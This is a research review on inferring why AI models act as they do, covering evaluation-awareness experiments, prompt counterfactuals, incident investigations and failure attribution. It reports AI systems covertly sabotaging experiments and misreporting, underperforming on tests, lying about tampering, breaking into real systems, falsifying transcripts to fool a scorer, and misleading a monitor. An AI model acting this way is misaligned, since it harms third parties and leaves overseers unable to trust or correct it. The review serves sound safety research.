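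For the intervention, they took one run with no remark about testing for each of 52 prompts. They replaced a randomly chosen sentence with one beginning "Wait, the user might be testing" and sampled 50 continuations. They compared each of 11 specific endings to that sentence with the general ending "me", after which the model refused 58.7% of the time.

| Ending | Type | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| my ability to follow complex instructions | Capability | 48.8% |
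| if I follow their instructions | Capability | 53.0% |
| if I can generate such content | Capability | 61.6% |
| me | General | 58.7% |
| my boundaries | Safety | 60.4% |
| if I'll generate harmful content | Safety | 68.5% |
| my ability to refuse | Safety | 70.7% |

The table shows six of the 11 endings. Ten of the 11 moved refusals in the predicted direction, with capability endings lowering them and safety endings raising them. The exception was "if I can generate such content". Three of the safety endings had effects small enough to be due to chance. In a second model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, only the same 10 endings moved refusals in the predicted direction.

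This is good evidence that wording matters, but part of the effect may have little to do with testing. The phrase "my ability to refuse" mentions refusing, and "harmful content" labels the request as harmful. The study also doesn't show how much a remark changes refusals compared with no remark. The model refused in 42.3% of the original runs, and the rate was higher after every inserted sentence. But the researchers didn't insert a neutral "Wait", and von Recum and colleagues found that many kinds of edit make models express doubt. In the original runs, the model also never mentioned testing, whereas some fresh continuations would have mentioned it even without an insertion.

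Zhuang and Aranguri also tried removal, by sampling continuations from just before and just after remarks the model had made on its own. When they sampled from just before a remark, 66% of the continuations soon contained a remark of the same kind, more than half of them in the next sentence. By comparison, about a third of all runs on the 55 prompts contained any remark about testing. The prompt, or the text before the remark, had already made the remark likely.

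The researchers drew no causal conclusion from this experiment because continuations in which the model repeats the remark differ from those in which it doesn't. Comparing all the continuations avoids this problem. The published counts give refusal rates of 74.6% after a safety remark and 73.5% when the model continued from just before one. For capability remarks, the rates were 45.5% and 45.7%.

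| Difference in refusals, Qwen3-32B | From the log | From an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Safety remark compared with capability remark | 32 points | 9 points (average over the inserted endings) |
| Safety remark compared with no remark | 45 points | 1 point (just after compared with just before) |

The intervention's 1-point estimate is too low, because the model made the remark again in 69% of the continuations that started before a safety remark. If these repeated remarks had the same effect as the original ones, the full effect of a remark would be about 4 points (1.1 divided by 0.31). The 45-point gap in the log also includes differences between prompts, and giving each prompt equal weight reduces it to 35 points. Even with both corrections, the effect suggested by the log is far larger than the one estimated from the intervention.

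### Changing the opening or the prompt

The largest effects come from *Evaluation Faking* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which began the reasoning of 17 models with a fixed passage indicating that this was an evaluation. The models received 313 forbidden requests together with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) that asked them to play a role. The share of safe responses rose by an average of 33 percentage points. For QwQ-32B it rose from 9% to 98%, while a few models hardly changed.

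Fan and colleagues take this as proof that recognizing a test makes models safer. But they compared the passage with the models' ordinary behavior, not with an unrelated passage of similar length. A role-play jailbreak depends on the model staying in character, so an unrelated opening passage might also have restored some refusals.

Statements in the prompt can also have a large effect. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues left the models' reasoning unedited but told them in their instructions that the task was an evaluation, describing its theme, measures and possible consequences. The share of safe responses rose by 27.1 points in a reasoning model based on Qwen2.5-32B, but by only 5.1 points in Llama 3.3 70B. The instructions caused these increases, but not necessarily by leading the models to write about the evaluation. In the ordinary version of Qwen2.5-32B, safe responses rose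 by 19.2 points, while responses that mentioned the evaluation rose by only 7.6 points, so that model probably often responded to the instructions without mentioning the evaluation.

### Why the results differ

The choice of model explains part of the disagreement. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found a clear response on harmful requests only in Qwen3-32B, which Zhuang and Aranguri also used. But Kimi K2.5 barely responded in the study by Knecht et al., while Aranguri and Bloom found an effect in it on FORTRESS, so something besides the model must account for that difference.

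The benchmark is a likely reason. Knecht and colleagues used plain requests that models nearly always handled safely. FORTRESS requests are harder to recognize as harmful or to resist, and Qwen3-32B refused about 45% of those in the selected set, so a remark could make a refusal more or less likely. Fan and colleagues used a jailbreak that worked on QwQ-32B more than 90% of the time, which left the most room for improvement.

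Fan and colleagues and Knecht and colleagues also found larger effects when the remark came at the start, where it can influence everything the model writes afterward. Two differently worded remarks about testing can produce refusal rates 22 percentage points apart. A study that inserts only general remarks, or averages results over several kinds, could miss effects of this size.

These explanations are plausible, but no experiment has varied all four factors together. A useful experiment would run Kimi K2.5 on both sets of harmful requests and insert the same remarks at the same positions, with neutral sentences for comparison. If the effect appeared only on FORTRESS, the benchmark would be the main reason for the disagreement.

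### Seven of twelve runs

Small samples can make a comparison of logs uninformative even without confounding. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed 12 models in a fictional AI company, where each worked on an experiment it had objected to. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced a file with zeros so that the experiment would do nothing, then reported that the job had finished normally. It committed covert sabotage of this kind in 11 of its 20 runs.

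| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Covert sabotage | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned a possible evaluation | 7 of 12 runs | 58% |
| Did not mention one | 4 of 8 runs | 50% |

The difference is 8 percentage points, and its 95% interval runs from about −30 to +45. The data are compatible with sabotage being much rarer, equally common, or much more common in runs that mention an evaluation. If one of the seven had ended differently, the rates would have been identical. Researchers would need about 560 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size. That many runs would narrow the interval but not remove any confounding.

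Comparing models doesn't settle the question either. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible evaluation in 60% of its runs, while the next model did so in 25% and models from other developers in at most 10%. Only one other model sabotaged covertly, in a single run. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore had the highest rates of both mentioning a test and covert sabotage, but it also differs from the other models in many other ways. Lynch and colleagues state that the pattern does not show that awareness caused the sabotage. They add that the mentions and the sabotage might both come from the model recognizing the scenario as a test, which it need not put into words.

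### Recognizing a test without saying so

Donnelly and colleagues define unverbalized evaluation awareness as an internal state in which a model recognizes a test, but which does not cause it to acknowledge the test in writing. If such a state affects behavior, inserting or deleting remarks about being tested can't reveal its full effect.

Internal signs that a prompt is a test often don't match what the model says about being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to distinguish test prompts from ordinary conversations. The probe did better than chance in all six models. But its scores were only weakly correlated with whether the model mentioned testing, with correlations always below 0.19. A judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. The probe may also have detected the typical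 style of test questions, which a model can register without concluding that it is being tested.

Steering changes a model's internal state directly, but its effects differ between models. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered models toward or away from test awareness and gave them harmful tasks. Steering QwQ toward awareness raised the share of tasks it carried out from 36.2% to 56.3%, perhaps because a model that thinks a task is an exercise sees no harm in it. Fan and colleagues had found the opposite for QwQ-32B when they wrote the idea of an evaluation into its reasoning. In Qwen3, steering away from awareness raised compliance from 20.1% to 41.8%, while steering toward it made almost no difference. A model that believes it is being tested may therefore try to look safe or to please the examiner.

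In a related experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic researchers suppressed internal features linked to ideas such as fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned evaluation less and misbehaved more, as one would expect if recognizing tests had been restraining it. But a feature for suspicious content might also help a model notice that a request is harmful, so suppressing it could increase misbehavior for that reason instead. Feng and colleagues faced the same difficulty and found that the loss of written remarks explained only a small part of the drop in refusals.

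Written remarks about being tested might still strengthen a change in behavior that begins internally. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports on a model trained to behave differently in tests. Steering the model toward an internal pattern for recognizing its situation made it act more as it did in tests, without a matching rise in such remarks. Further experiments that combined steering with suppression suggested that writing about the test reinforced the change in behavior.

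Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, tested directly whether a model's behavior reverts when statements like "this is a test" are gone. They trained models to use Python type hints more often in settings that looked like evaluations. Type hints are optional labels that state what kind of data a variable holds. They are harmless and easy to count, so a surplus can suggest that a model is treating a task as a test.

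The researchers then resampled the reasoning until they could detect no remarks about evaluation. Their main model, a version of Nemotron, still used more type hints in the test-like settings, with a gap of 7.0%. In a smaller Qwen3.5 model, the gap was 65.3%. A tester would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of remarks that the models were behaving as they would in ordinary use.

The models might have learned to respond to certain features of a prompt without forming anything like a belief that they were being tested. To look for a more general representation, Montoya and colleagues trained probes on tasks that involved no coding, then applied them to coding runs with the remarks removed. Given one response from a test-like setting and one from an ordinary setting, the probe ranked them correctly 81% of the time for Nemotron and 71% for Qwen3.5, where guessing would give 50%. This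 makes a general internal representation of tests more likely, but it does not prove that the representation produced the type hints. Because the researchers trained the behavior in, the experiment also does not show how often ordinary models recognize a test and act on it without writing that down.

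## Changing the situation to find out why a model acted

Editing the reasoning can miss motives that a model never writes down, so researchers also change a detail of the situation, such as a fact in a document or the recipient of an email, and rerun the model from the start. If the model acted because of that detail, it should act differently when the detail changes.

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues developed this approach in *Why Did My Model Do That?* (March 2026) for cases where a model does something suspicious. For example, a coding agent might put a bug in the software that monitors it. The agent could be working against its developers or have made a mistake, and the developers would need to respond differently in each case.

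Their investigations follow roughly the same steps.

1. Replace the suspicious material with something harmless, to check that the behavior depends on it.
2. Read the reasoning in many runs and list the possible motives.
3. For each motive, change one feature of the prompt or environment that should matter only if the model has that motive. The researchers call this a prompt counterfactual.
4. Read the new reasoning to check that the model understood the change as intended.
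5. Combine several changes, and compare the results with other evidence, such as the model's answers to questions about its motives.

### Why Kimi K2.5 warned investors

In one test, Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors to fund a company. Among the company's files, it found a legal review revealing that the largest client was a government agency in Myanmar, which used the product to track an ethnic minority. The model disclosed this in the email in 65% of runs. In most of the others, it improved the pitch without mentioning the surveillance. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with routine content, the model never added a warning.

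The model's reasoning mentioned human rights, the law, the investors' interests and the lack of human review. The researchers changed the features related to these concerns one at a time.

| Change | Runs with disclosure |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The product tracks vehicles instead of people | 35% |
| No mention of an automated workflow with little human review | 51% |
| The legal review states that investors face no risk | 54% |
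| The legal review states that the operations are lawful | 56% |
| The company is in Sweden instead of Myanmar | 59% |
| The files warn that disclosure would badly damage the company | 64% |

Removing the ethical content had about twice the effect of any other change in the table. Without that content, the model still disclosed the client's activities in 35% of runs, so ethical concern was probably not the only motive.

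The recipient mattered even more. With the same files, the model disclosed the surveillance in 88% of emails to the company's board, 65% to new investors and 56% to a possible buyer of the company. The rate was 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for landlords. Singh and colleagues still consider ethical concern about the surveillance the main reason for disclosure. They conclude, though, that the model was also protecting recipients who might lose money, since a purely ethical objection would have produced more similar rates. But changing the recipient also changes what a normal email would contain. The model may have kept an internal legal document from a reporter because it was confidential, or left it out of an email to landlords because it seemed irrelevant.

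The researchers also had the model write a note explaining each edit to the email. In runs where the model disclosed, nearly all the notes mentioned protecting investors and complying with the law, while 84% mentioned ethical concerns. Yet removing the ethical content reduced disclosure by 30 points, while removing the risk to investors reduced it by 11 and removing the legal concern by 9. A model can mention a reason every time even if it would usually have acted the same way without it.

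The model's account of its motives also depended on the question. When the researchers asked it to rank five motives, it most often put human rights first, which matched the experiment's result. When they asked why it had warned the investors in particular, and let it choose between protecting them, holding the company accountable and some other reason, it chose protecting them in all 70 cases. That answer is weak evidence, because the model was explaining a decision it had already made and choosing from a list the researchers had written.

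### Causes that do not add up

The first five changes in the table lowered disclosure by 30, 14, 11, 9 and 6 points. These add up to 70 points, more than the original rate of 65%, so they can't all be separate shares of the cause. The effect of removing one reason depends on which other reasons remain.

Moving the company to Sweden made little difference on its own. The researchers then repeated this change after removing several stronger reasons for disclosure. They tested it with and without a line in the legal review indicating that the company had given investors a misleading description of the client.

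| | Misleading description mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Myanmar | 18% | 19% |
| Sweden | 13% | 3% |

Changing only the country lowered the rate by 5 points, and removing only the line raised it by 1. If the effects were additive, making both changes would have left the rate at 14%. It fell to 3%. The interaction is the difference between the observed rate and the additive prediction:

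interaction = 3 − (18 − 5 + 1) = −11 percentage points

One explanation is that, in some runs, either the country or the misleading description alone was enough to prompt disclosure. Removing only one would then have little effect, so a researcher who tested each separately might wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Six features with two settings each produce 64 versions of the situation, so running each version 100 times would take 6,400 runs. A researcher could start by removing all the suspected causes together, then restore them one at a time. A feature that raises the rate of the behavior on its own is a cause in that setting, even if removing it from the original situation changes nothing.

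### When an edit changes more than intended

A model may interpret an edited prompt in an unexpected way. Singh and colleagues encountered this problem in a version of the email test in which the client used surveillance to relocate people for government building projects. A general statement that the operations were lawful cut disclosure from 62% to 33%, while a statement citing specific laws cut it only to 46%. Both statements were meant to remove the same legal concern, and the researchers don't know why the general one had a larger effect.

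An edit can also introduce a new cause. In another test, Kimi K2 Thinking had to guess a secret number from unreliable hints, but it could cheat by reading the answer from a file. It cheated in 76.8% of runs when the prompt described the task as a serious evaluation and in 56.5% when the prompt called it a casual game. In its reasoning, the model was more likely to treat the casual version as a puzzle with a hidden trick, which probably encouraged cheating. The 20-point drop may therefore understate the effect of removing the serious description.

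Sometimes an edit doesn't change the model's interpretation enough. DeepSeek R1 took a math test after reading that a score above 50% would get it retrained to remove its abilities instead of deployed. It deliberately did badly in 60.5% of runs, which looked like self-preservation, but its reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether the developers wanted a low score. The researchers added a sentence asking for an accurate picture of its maximum ability, and it still underperformed in 34.9% of runs. This remaining underperformance can't simply be attributed to self-preservation, because in many runs the model read the new sentence and still decided that the documentation required a low score.

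More thorough edits reduced the rate to 4.2%. OpenAI's o3, which had started at 31.6%, also stopped underperforming. Singh and colleagues conclude that confusion explained nearly all of the behavior. That is plausible, but the edits could also have weakened a self-preservation motive. One edit removed a sentence about deciding whether to deploy the model, and another moved the threat to a list of deleted text, where the model might have taken it less seriously. A better test would make the developers' wishes equally clear in two versions and vary only whether a high score had bad consequences for the model.

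### DeepSeek R1 and a note from itself

In another experiment, DeepSeek R1 found a note that appeared to be from an earlier instance of itself. According to the note, the earlier instance had replaced the questions in a math test with easy ones, so that nobody could use the results to develop autonomous weapons. After taking the test, the model had to report whether it had noticed anything suspicious. It answered no in 46.9% of runs. When the note came from a whistleblowing developer instead, the rate fell to 7.4%. The other models' rates fell by half at most.

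R1's reasoning in one run included a possible explanation, "We are the same model, so we must be consistent". Singh and colleagues also considered whether R1 found a note from itself more believable. R1 expressed doubt about the note in 12.2% of runs when it came from the earlier instance and 16.6% when it came from the developer. This small gap makes that explanation less likely, although R1 could have had doubts that it didn't write down.

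The researchers then resampled R1's reasoning, rejecting any sentence that relied on who had written the note. The rate of deception fell from 46.9% to 33.0%. This drop was about a third as large as the one from changing the note's author. Sentences about the author therefore seem to contribute to the deception. The author could also affect R1's answer in other ways, since the note remained in the prompt.

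Singh and colleagues tentatively conclude that R1 was motivated mainly by a wish to be consistent with itself, rather than by ethical concern about weapons. But R1 rarely lied when the earlier instance had tampered with the test for fun. Its deception depended on both who had tampered with the test and why, so the experiment can't show that R1 cared only about consistency. R1 also deceived much less often when the researchers removed the note's closing line, "I hope you understand why I did this," so it may have been responding partly to an appeal for loyalty.

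### Anthropic's first account of three incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic had to explain real incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to find secret information on a fictional target. The prompt told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. The evidence for this was largely the models' written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5, for example, considered whether it was on the real internet, decided it was in a simulation, and uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment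 failure" (the harness is the software around the model).

Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognizing that its target was real, while an internal research model stopped once it recognized a real company. Because the research model was the newest of the three models, Anthropic saw the pattern as consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautioned that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

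In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from their statements alone. Its researchers had since restarted the models from points in the original transcripts, changed the evidence the models saw and sampled new continuations. In longer continuations, another Claude model simulated the results of tool calls. The researchers had also paused the transcripts to ask the models questions and examined the models' activations.

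They concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue the task even when this could cause harm.

### How the models responded to clearer evidence

If Mythos 5 acted only because it thought the internet was simulated, evidence that the internet was real should have made the model stop. The researchers tested similar explanations for the other models.

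| Model | Change to the transcript | Runs that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Internal research model | None | 94.5% |
| Internal research model | The real company made to look fictional | 100% |
| Internal research model | The reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 0% |
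| Opus 4.7 | None | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

The measured outcomes differ between models. For Mythos 5, the researchers measured whether it acted against systems outside the exercise, starting just before it committed to uploading the software. For the internal model, they measured whether it failed to stop within ten actions. The figures for Opus 4.7 include viewing public pages as well as more harmful actions.

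The added signs raised the share of runs in which Mythos 5 stated that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but they did not make it less likely to go ahead. It stopped using the original route only when a line in the output left no doubt that the host was real. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs. Its belief about the situation therefore mattered, as Anthropic had first thought, but a serious possibility of harming real systems was not enough to stop it, which is good evidence of recklessness.

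To study biased reasoning, the researchers showed each piece of evidence from the run to a fresh instance of Mythos 5. It judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly described the evidence as real after only about 1% of actions. Anthropic concluded that the preceding context had biased the model's judgment.

Some of this gap could be reasonable. The original model's prompt had ruled out internet access, while the fresh instance was given only the evidence. The researchers also asked the fresh instance whether the evidence was real, whereas the original model often didn't discuss the question. A fairer comparison would give a fresh instance the original prompt and ask it about the same evidence, without showing it the original model's actions.

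Other results support Anthropic's conclusion more directly. When Mythos 5 admitted that it might cause real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when three turns separated them. The model's own recent actions seemed to make it more likely to continue.

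A method that produces written descriptions of a model's activations gave weaker results. For 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence of a hidden belief, because the method can produce false descriptions.

### A fortunate stop and a missing permission

In July, the internal research model had looked like the most encouraging case because it stopped by itself. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognized the real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the original run had shown a rare outcome.

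The model might still have stopped eventually. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 68% chance of stopping within 200 actions. But if the same mistaken reasoning carried over from one decision to the next, it could continue much longer. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

The model stopped in every run when its reasoning began with a statement that the situation was real. A neutral statement raised the stopping rate to 14%, so inserting text may have had some effect regardless of its content. The difference between 14% and 100% is still strong evidence that the model would stop if it fully accepted that the company was real. In a separate experiment, the researchers let the model end the task without a penalty if the environment had failed. In every run that started from the point where it lost access to its assigned target,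 it then gave up within four turns. Its inability to leave the task had therefore contributed to what it did after losing access.

Opus 4.7 responded differently because it already knew that the company was real. It assumed that the company had agreed to take part in the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, while the banner and the operator's note had large effects. Anthropic concludes that the model's behavior depended mainly on whether it thought it had permission.

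The banner and the note also told the model not to proceed, so the model could have stopped because it was told to, without having held any belief about permission. A researcher could test this by adding a document that shows the company had never heard of the exercise but doesn't tell the model what to do. If Opus 4.7 still stopped, that would be better evidence that it had attacked because it assumed it had permission.

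When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorization, it answered yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's systems, the model always conceded that it did not. The model may never have thought the matter through, or the second question may have pushed it toward the expected answer. The edited transcripts avoid some of this difficulty because the researchers measured what the model did next.

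Anthropic writes that it trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them, but its own results give reason for caution. An automated monitor that could read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled the monitor. When the researchers removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

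### Repeating the incidents in a simulation

Restarting a model from an old transcript leaves its earlier actions in place, which may make it more likely to continue them. Anthropic therefore also built new scenarios that models started from the beginning. One was a cybersecurity exercise whose only solution was outside the permitted systems. An AI auditor ran the simulated environment and tried to elicit bad behavior. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

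These rates don't predict how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use. The auditor adapted the scenario to provoke misconduct, and Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise outside testing. The company also cautions that the models' exact ranking could depend on how the auditor worked.

A larger problem is that the environment really was simulated. Mythos 5 treated everything as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the rest, it thought the infrastructure was real but the people or organizations it encountered were bots or actors. The two newer models took severely harmful actions only when they stated that the environment was a simulation. Because they were right, their reasoning was less clearly biased than in the original incidents. The experiment can't show whether they would act the same way if they mistook the real internet for a simulation.

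Anthropic also looked for a cause in training. Researchers took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued training it with more exercises that teach a model to respect boundaries, including when a task is impossible. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the resulting model averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This suggests the additional training would have reduced the bias, but it does not identify what originally produced it. Anthropic found no single root cause.

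### Explaining the attack on Hugging Face

In the largest incident of that summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

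METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and were looking for another way to get a passing score. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

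Some of the evidence comes from AI analysts, which labeled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive found in the transcript | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
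| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target of the task | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail. Even if the labels are all correct, they don't show how much each motive mattered. In the funding-email test, the motives that Kimi K2.5 mentioned most often had smaller effects than the ethical content. All 100 agents in the table joined the attack, so it doesn't show whether agents that stayed out had the same motives.

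The agents' actions provide further support. They had organized large projects to understand or deceive the scorer before the attack began, and the search for Hugging Face credentials grew out of this work. But participation rose from about 20% to more than 90% of the agents on the board after one announced a way in. The announcement, the example of other agents, or a general interest in gaining access could have contributed, and we can't separate these influences using transcripts alone.

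METR also argues that impossible tasks led agents to search for ways to cheat. The agents didn't choose their tasks, so comparing agents given impossible tasks with agents given possible ones could provide fairly good evidence, although the tasks might also differ in other ways. But the transcripts covered only agents that had used the message board. If impossible tasks made agents more likely to find the board, comparing agents within this group could give the wrong answer.

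### Falsified transcripts and missing access

The investigators also had to consider whether the transcripts were accurate. The agents wrongly thought that the scorer would read their transcripts, and some learned to make the record show a different action from the one they took. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained clear evidence of such falsification. All the cases the investigators found were small tests. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some known cases and more careful falsification would be harder to detect. Most transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity for other reasons.

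The falsification probably doesn't overturn the account of the agents' motives, which is based on many transcripts and the messages between agents. It would matter more for a claim about a single run. If an agent has changed the record of what it did, an analyst may assign the run to the wrong group or look for the cause of an action that never happened.

The AI analysts were another source of uncertainty. They were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found that the analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts they read, and it could not rule out deliberate deception.

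Researchers could test the proposed motive by telling some agents exactly how the scorer worked, leaving others uncertain, and giving both groups the chance to break into the same simulated outside system. If wanting to understand the scorer was the main motive, far fewer of the informed agents should break in. The investigators could not run this test on the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access after the incident.

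METR says the agreed scope of its investigation did not include how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Answering the first question would probably require training records and earlier versions of the model, and answering the second would require running the model in altered situations. In July, Anthropic announced that it was discussing a review of its own incidents that would let METR run the models involved. Anthropic's September assessment describes a signed agreement for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the incident period and to employees who may share confidential information.

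## Finding the step that made an agent fail

When an agent fails at a long task, its developers want to know where it went wrong so that they can fix it. Failure attribution means using the record of a failed run to identify the step that caused the failure. Many systems combine agents with different roles, such as planning and browsing the web, so their developers also want to know which agent was responsible.

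Which step made an agent fail depends on how we define a cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which defines the cause as the earliest step at which a correct action would have made the run succeed. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point at which failure becomes inevitable. Under this second definition, if one agent invents a fact and another agent, whose job is to check facts, misses it, the checker is to blame. Both definitions depend on what would have happened after a different action, which the log doesn't contain.

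### How well judges do from the log

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Software assembled the team in 126 of the runs, and people designed it in the other 58. Human annotators read each run and marked the decisive step. Researchers give a language model the logs and count how often it picks the step the annotators marked.

| Runs | Method | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, software-assembled teams | Random guess | 11.9% |
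| | Original 2025 result | 25.5% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 45.2% |
| | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 | 45.2% to 50.0% |
| Who&When, hand-designed teams | Original 2025 result | 8.8% |
| | Always naming the last step | 12% |

The figures for recent models come from *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026). Newer judges do much better than the first ones, though the prompts differed. They still miss about half of the labeled steps, but many misses are close. In *DeFA* (2026), judges that read the log one step at a time named the exact step in 22% to 27% of all Who&When runs and came within three steps of it in about 60%.

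Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures with complete records, and a judge found the labeled step in 30% of them. When they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the rate fell to 17%. Later steps can also distract a judge. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that these steps inherit an earlier mistake and may look worse than the step that introduced it.

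A judge can score well without understanding the run. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) examined agents that handle airline and retail customers. On three sets of these runs, a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time, more often than any method the paper tested. Most of the agents had given up, and by convention the label goes to the step where they gave up.

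Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs and found that only 66 (11.1%) contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the others, the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped, so no action had ruined the run.

### Why the reference labels are uncertain

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the system had made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents shared the blame. For example, a planning agent told a browsing agent to click on a control that didn't exist, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

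GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the 15 clear cases and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. Uncertain labels probably explain part of the judges' low scores, although the uncertain runs may also be harder to diagnose.

Other annotators have had similar trouble. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people marked the earliest point worth correcting in each of 536 failures, and all three chose the same point in 74% of them.

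### Editing a step and running on

Ma and colleagues responded by treating each diagnosis as a hypothesis to test. Their system, DoVer, works in four stages.

1. A language model divides the failed run into separate attempts, starting a new one wherever the agents made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it proposes a faulty step and explains what went wrong.
3. It writes a correction, which is either a new plan or a clearer instruction from the planning agent to another agent.
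4. The system restores the run to that step, applies the correction and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little or no further progress. The result is inconclusive if, for instance, the agents don't follow the correction.

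| Tasks | Edited runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, web tasks from AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| Who&When, general tasks from GAIA | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| Easier GAIA tasks | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |

On a set of math problems with a different agent system, 49% of edited runs succeeded.

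In one inconclusive case, the correction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article. The agent had no tool for doing so and scrolled down only one screen, so the diagnosis could still have been right. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved the handling of PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

The success rates include any runs that would have succeeded on a second attempt without a correction. Agents often get a different result when they try again. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same settings, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. A failed run can also succeed by luck when repeated. One system had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve and never obtained the weather records. On a rerun, it still didn't have the records, but it guessed 30% from general knowledge and the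 grader accepted the answer.

### Comparing an edit with a second chance

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) remove this luck with a control they call a placebo. They restore the run to the chosen step, then continue it five times after the corrected action and five times after the agent's original action.

repair = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

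Thirteen models were tested as diagnosticians on 62 agent failures in a simulated online shop. Each model read a failed run and could replace one action. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email at step 43. Nine models rewrote the email. After each rewrite, the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five after the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed a refund at step 42. The agent then failed in all five continuations, compared with two of five after the original refund.

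Grok 4.7 had the best score across the 62 failures, at 51 percentage points (40 to 63), but the researchers could not establish a difference between any two models. When they restarted runs from a random step without changing anything, 27.7% of continuations succeeded. Without this control, they would have credited that success to the diagnosis.

A repair can work even when it's made after the step where the problem began. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment could fix the run, and both count under their score. The score suits a developer who wants a working fix, but one who wants to prevent the next failure would probably learn more from step 5.

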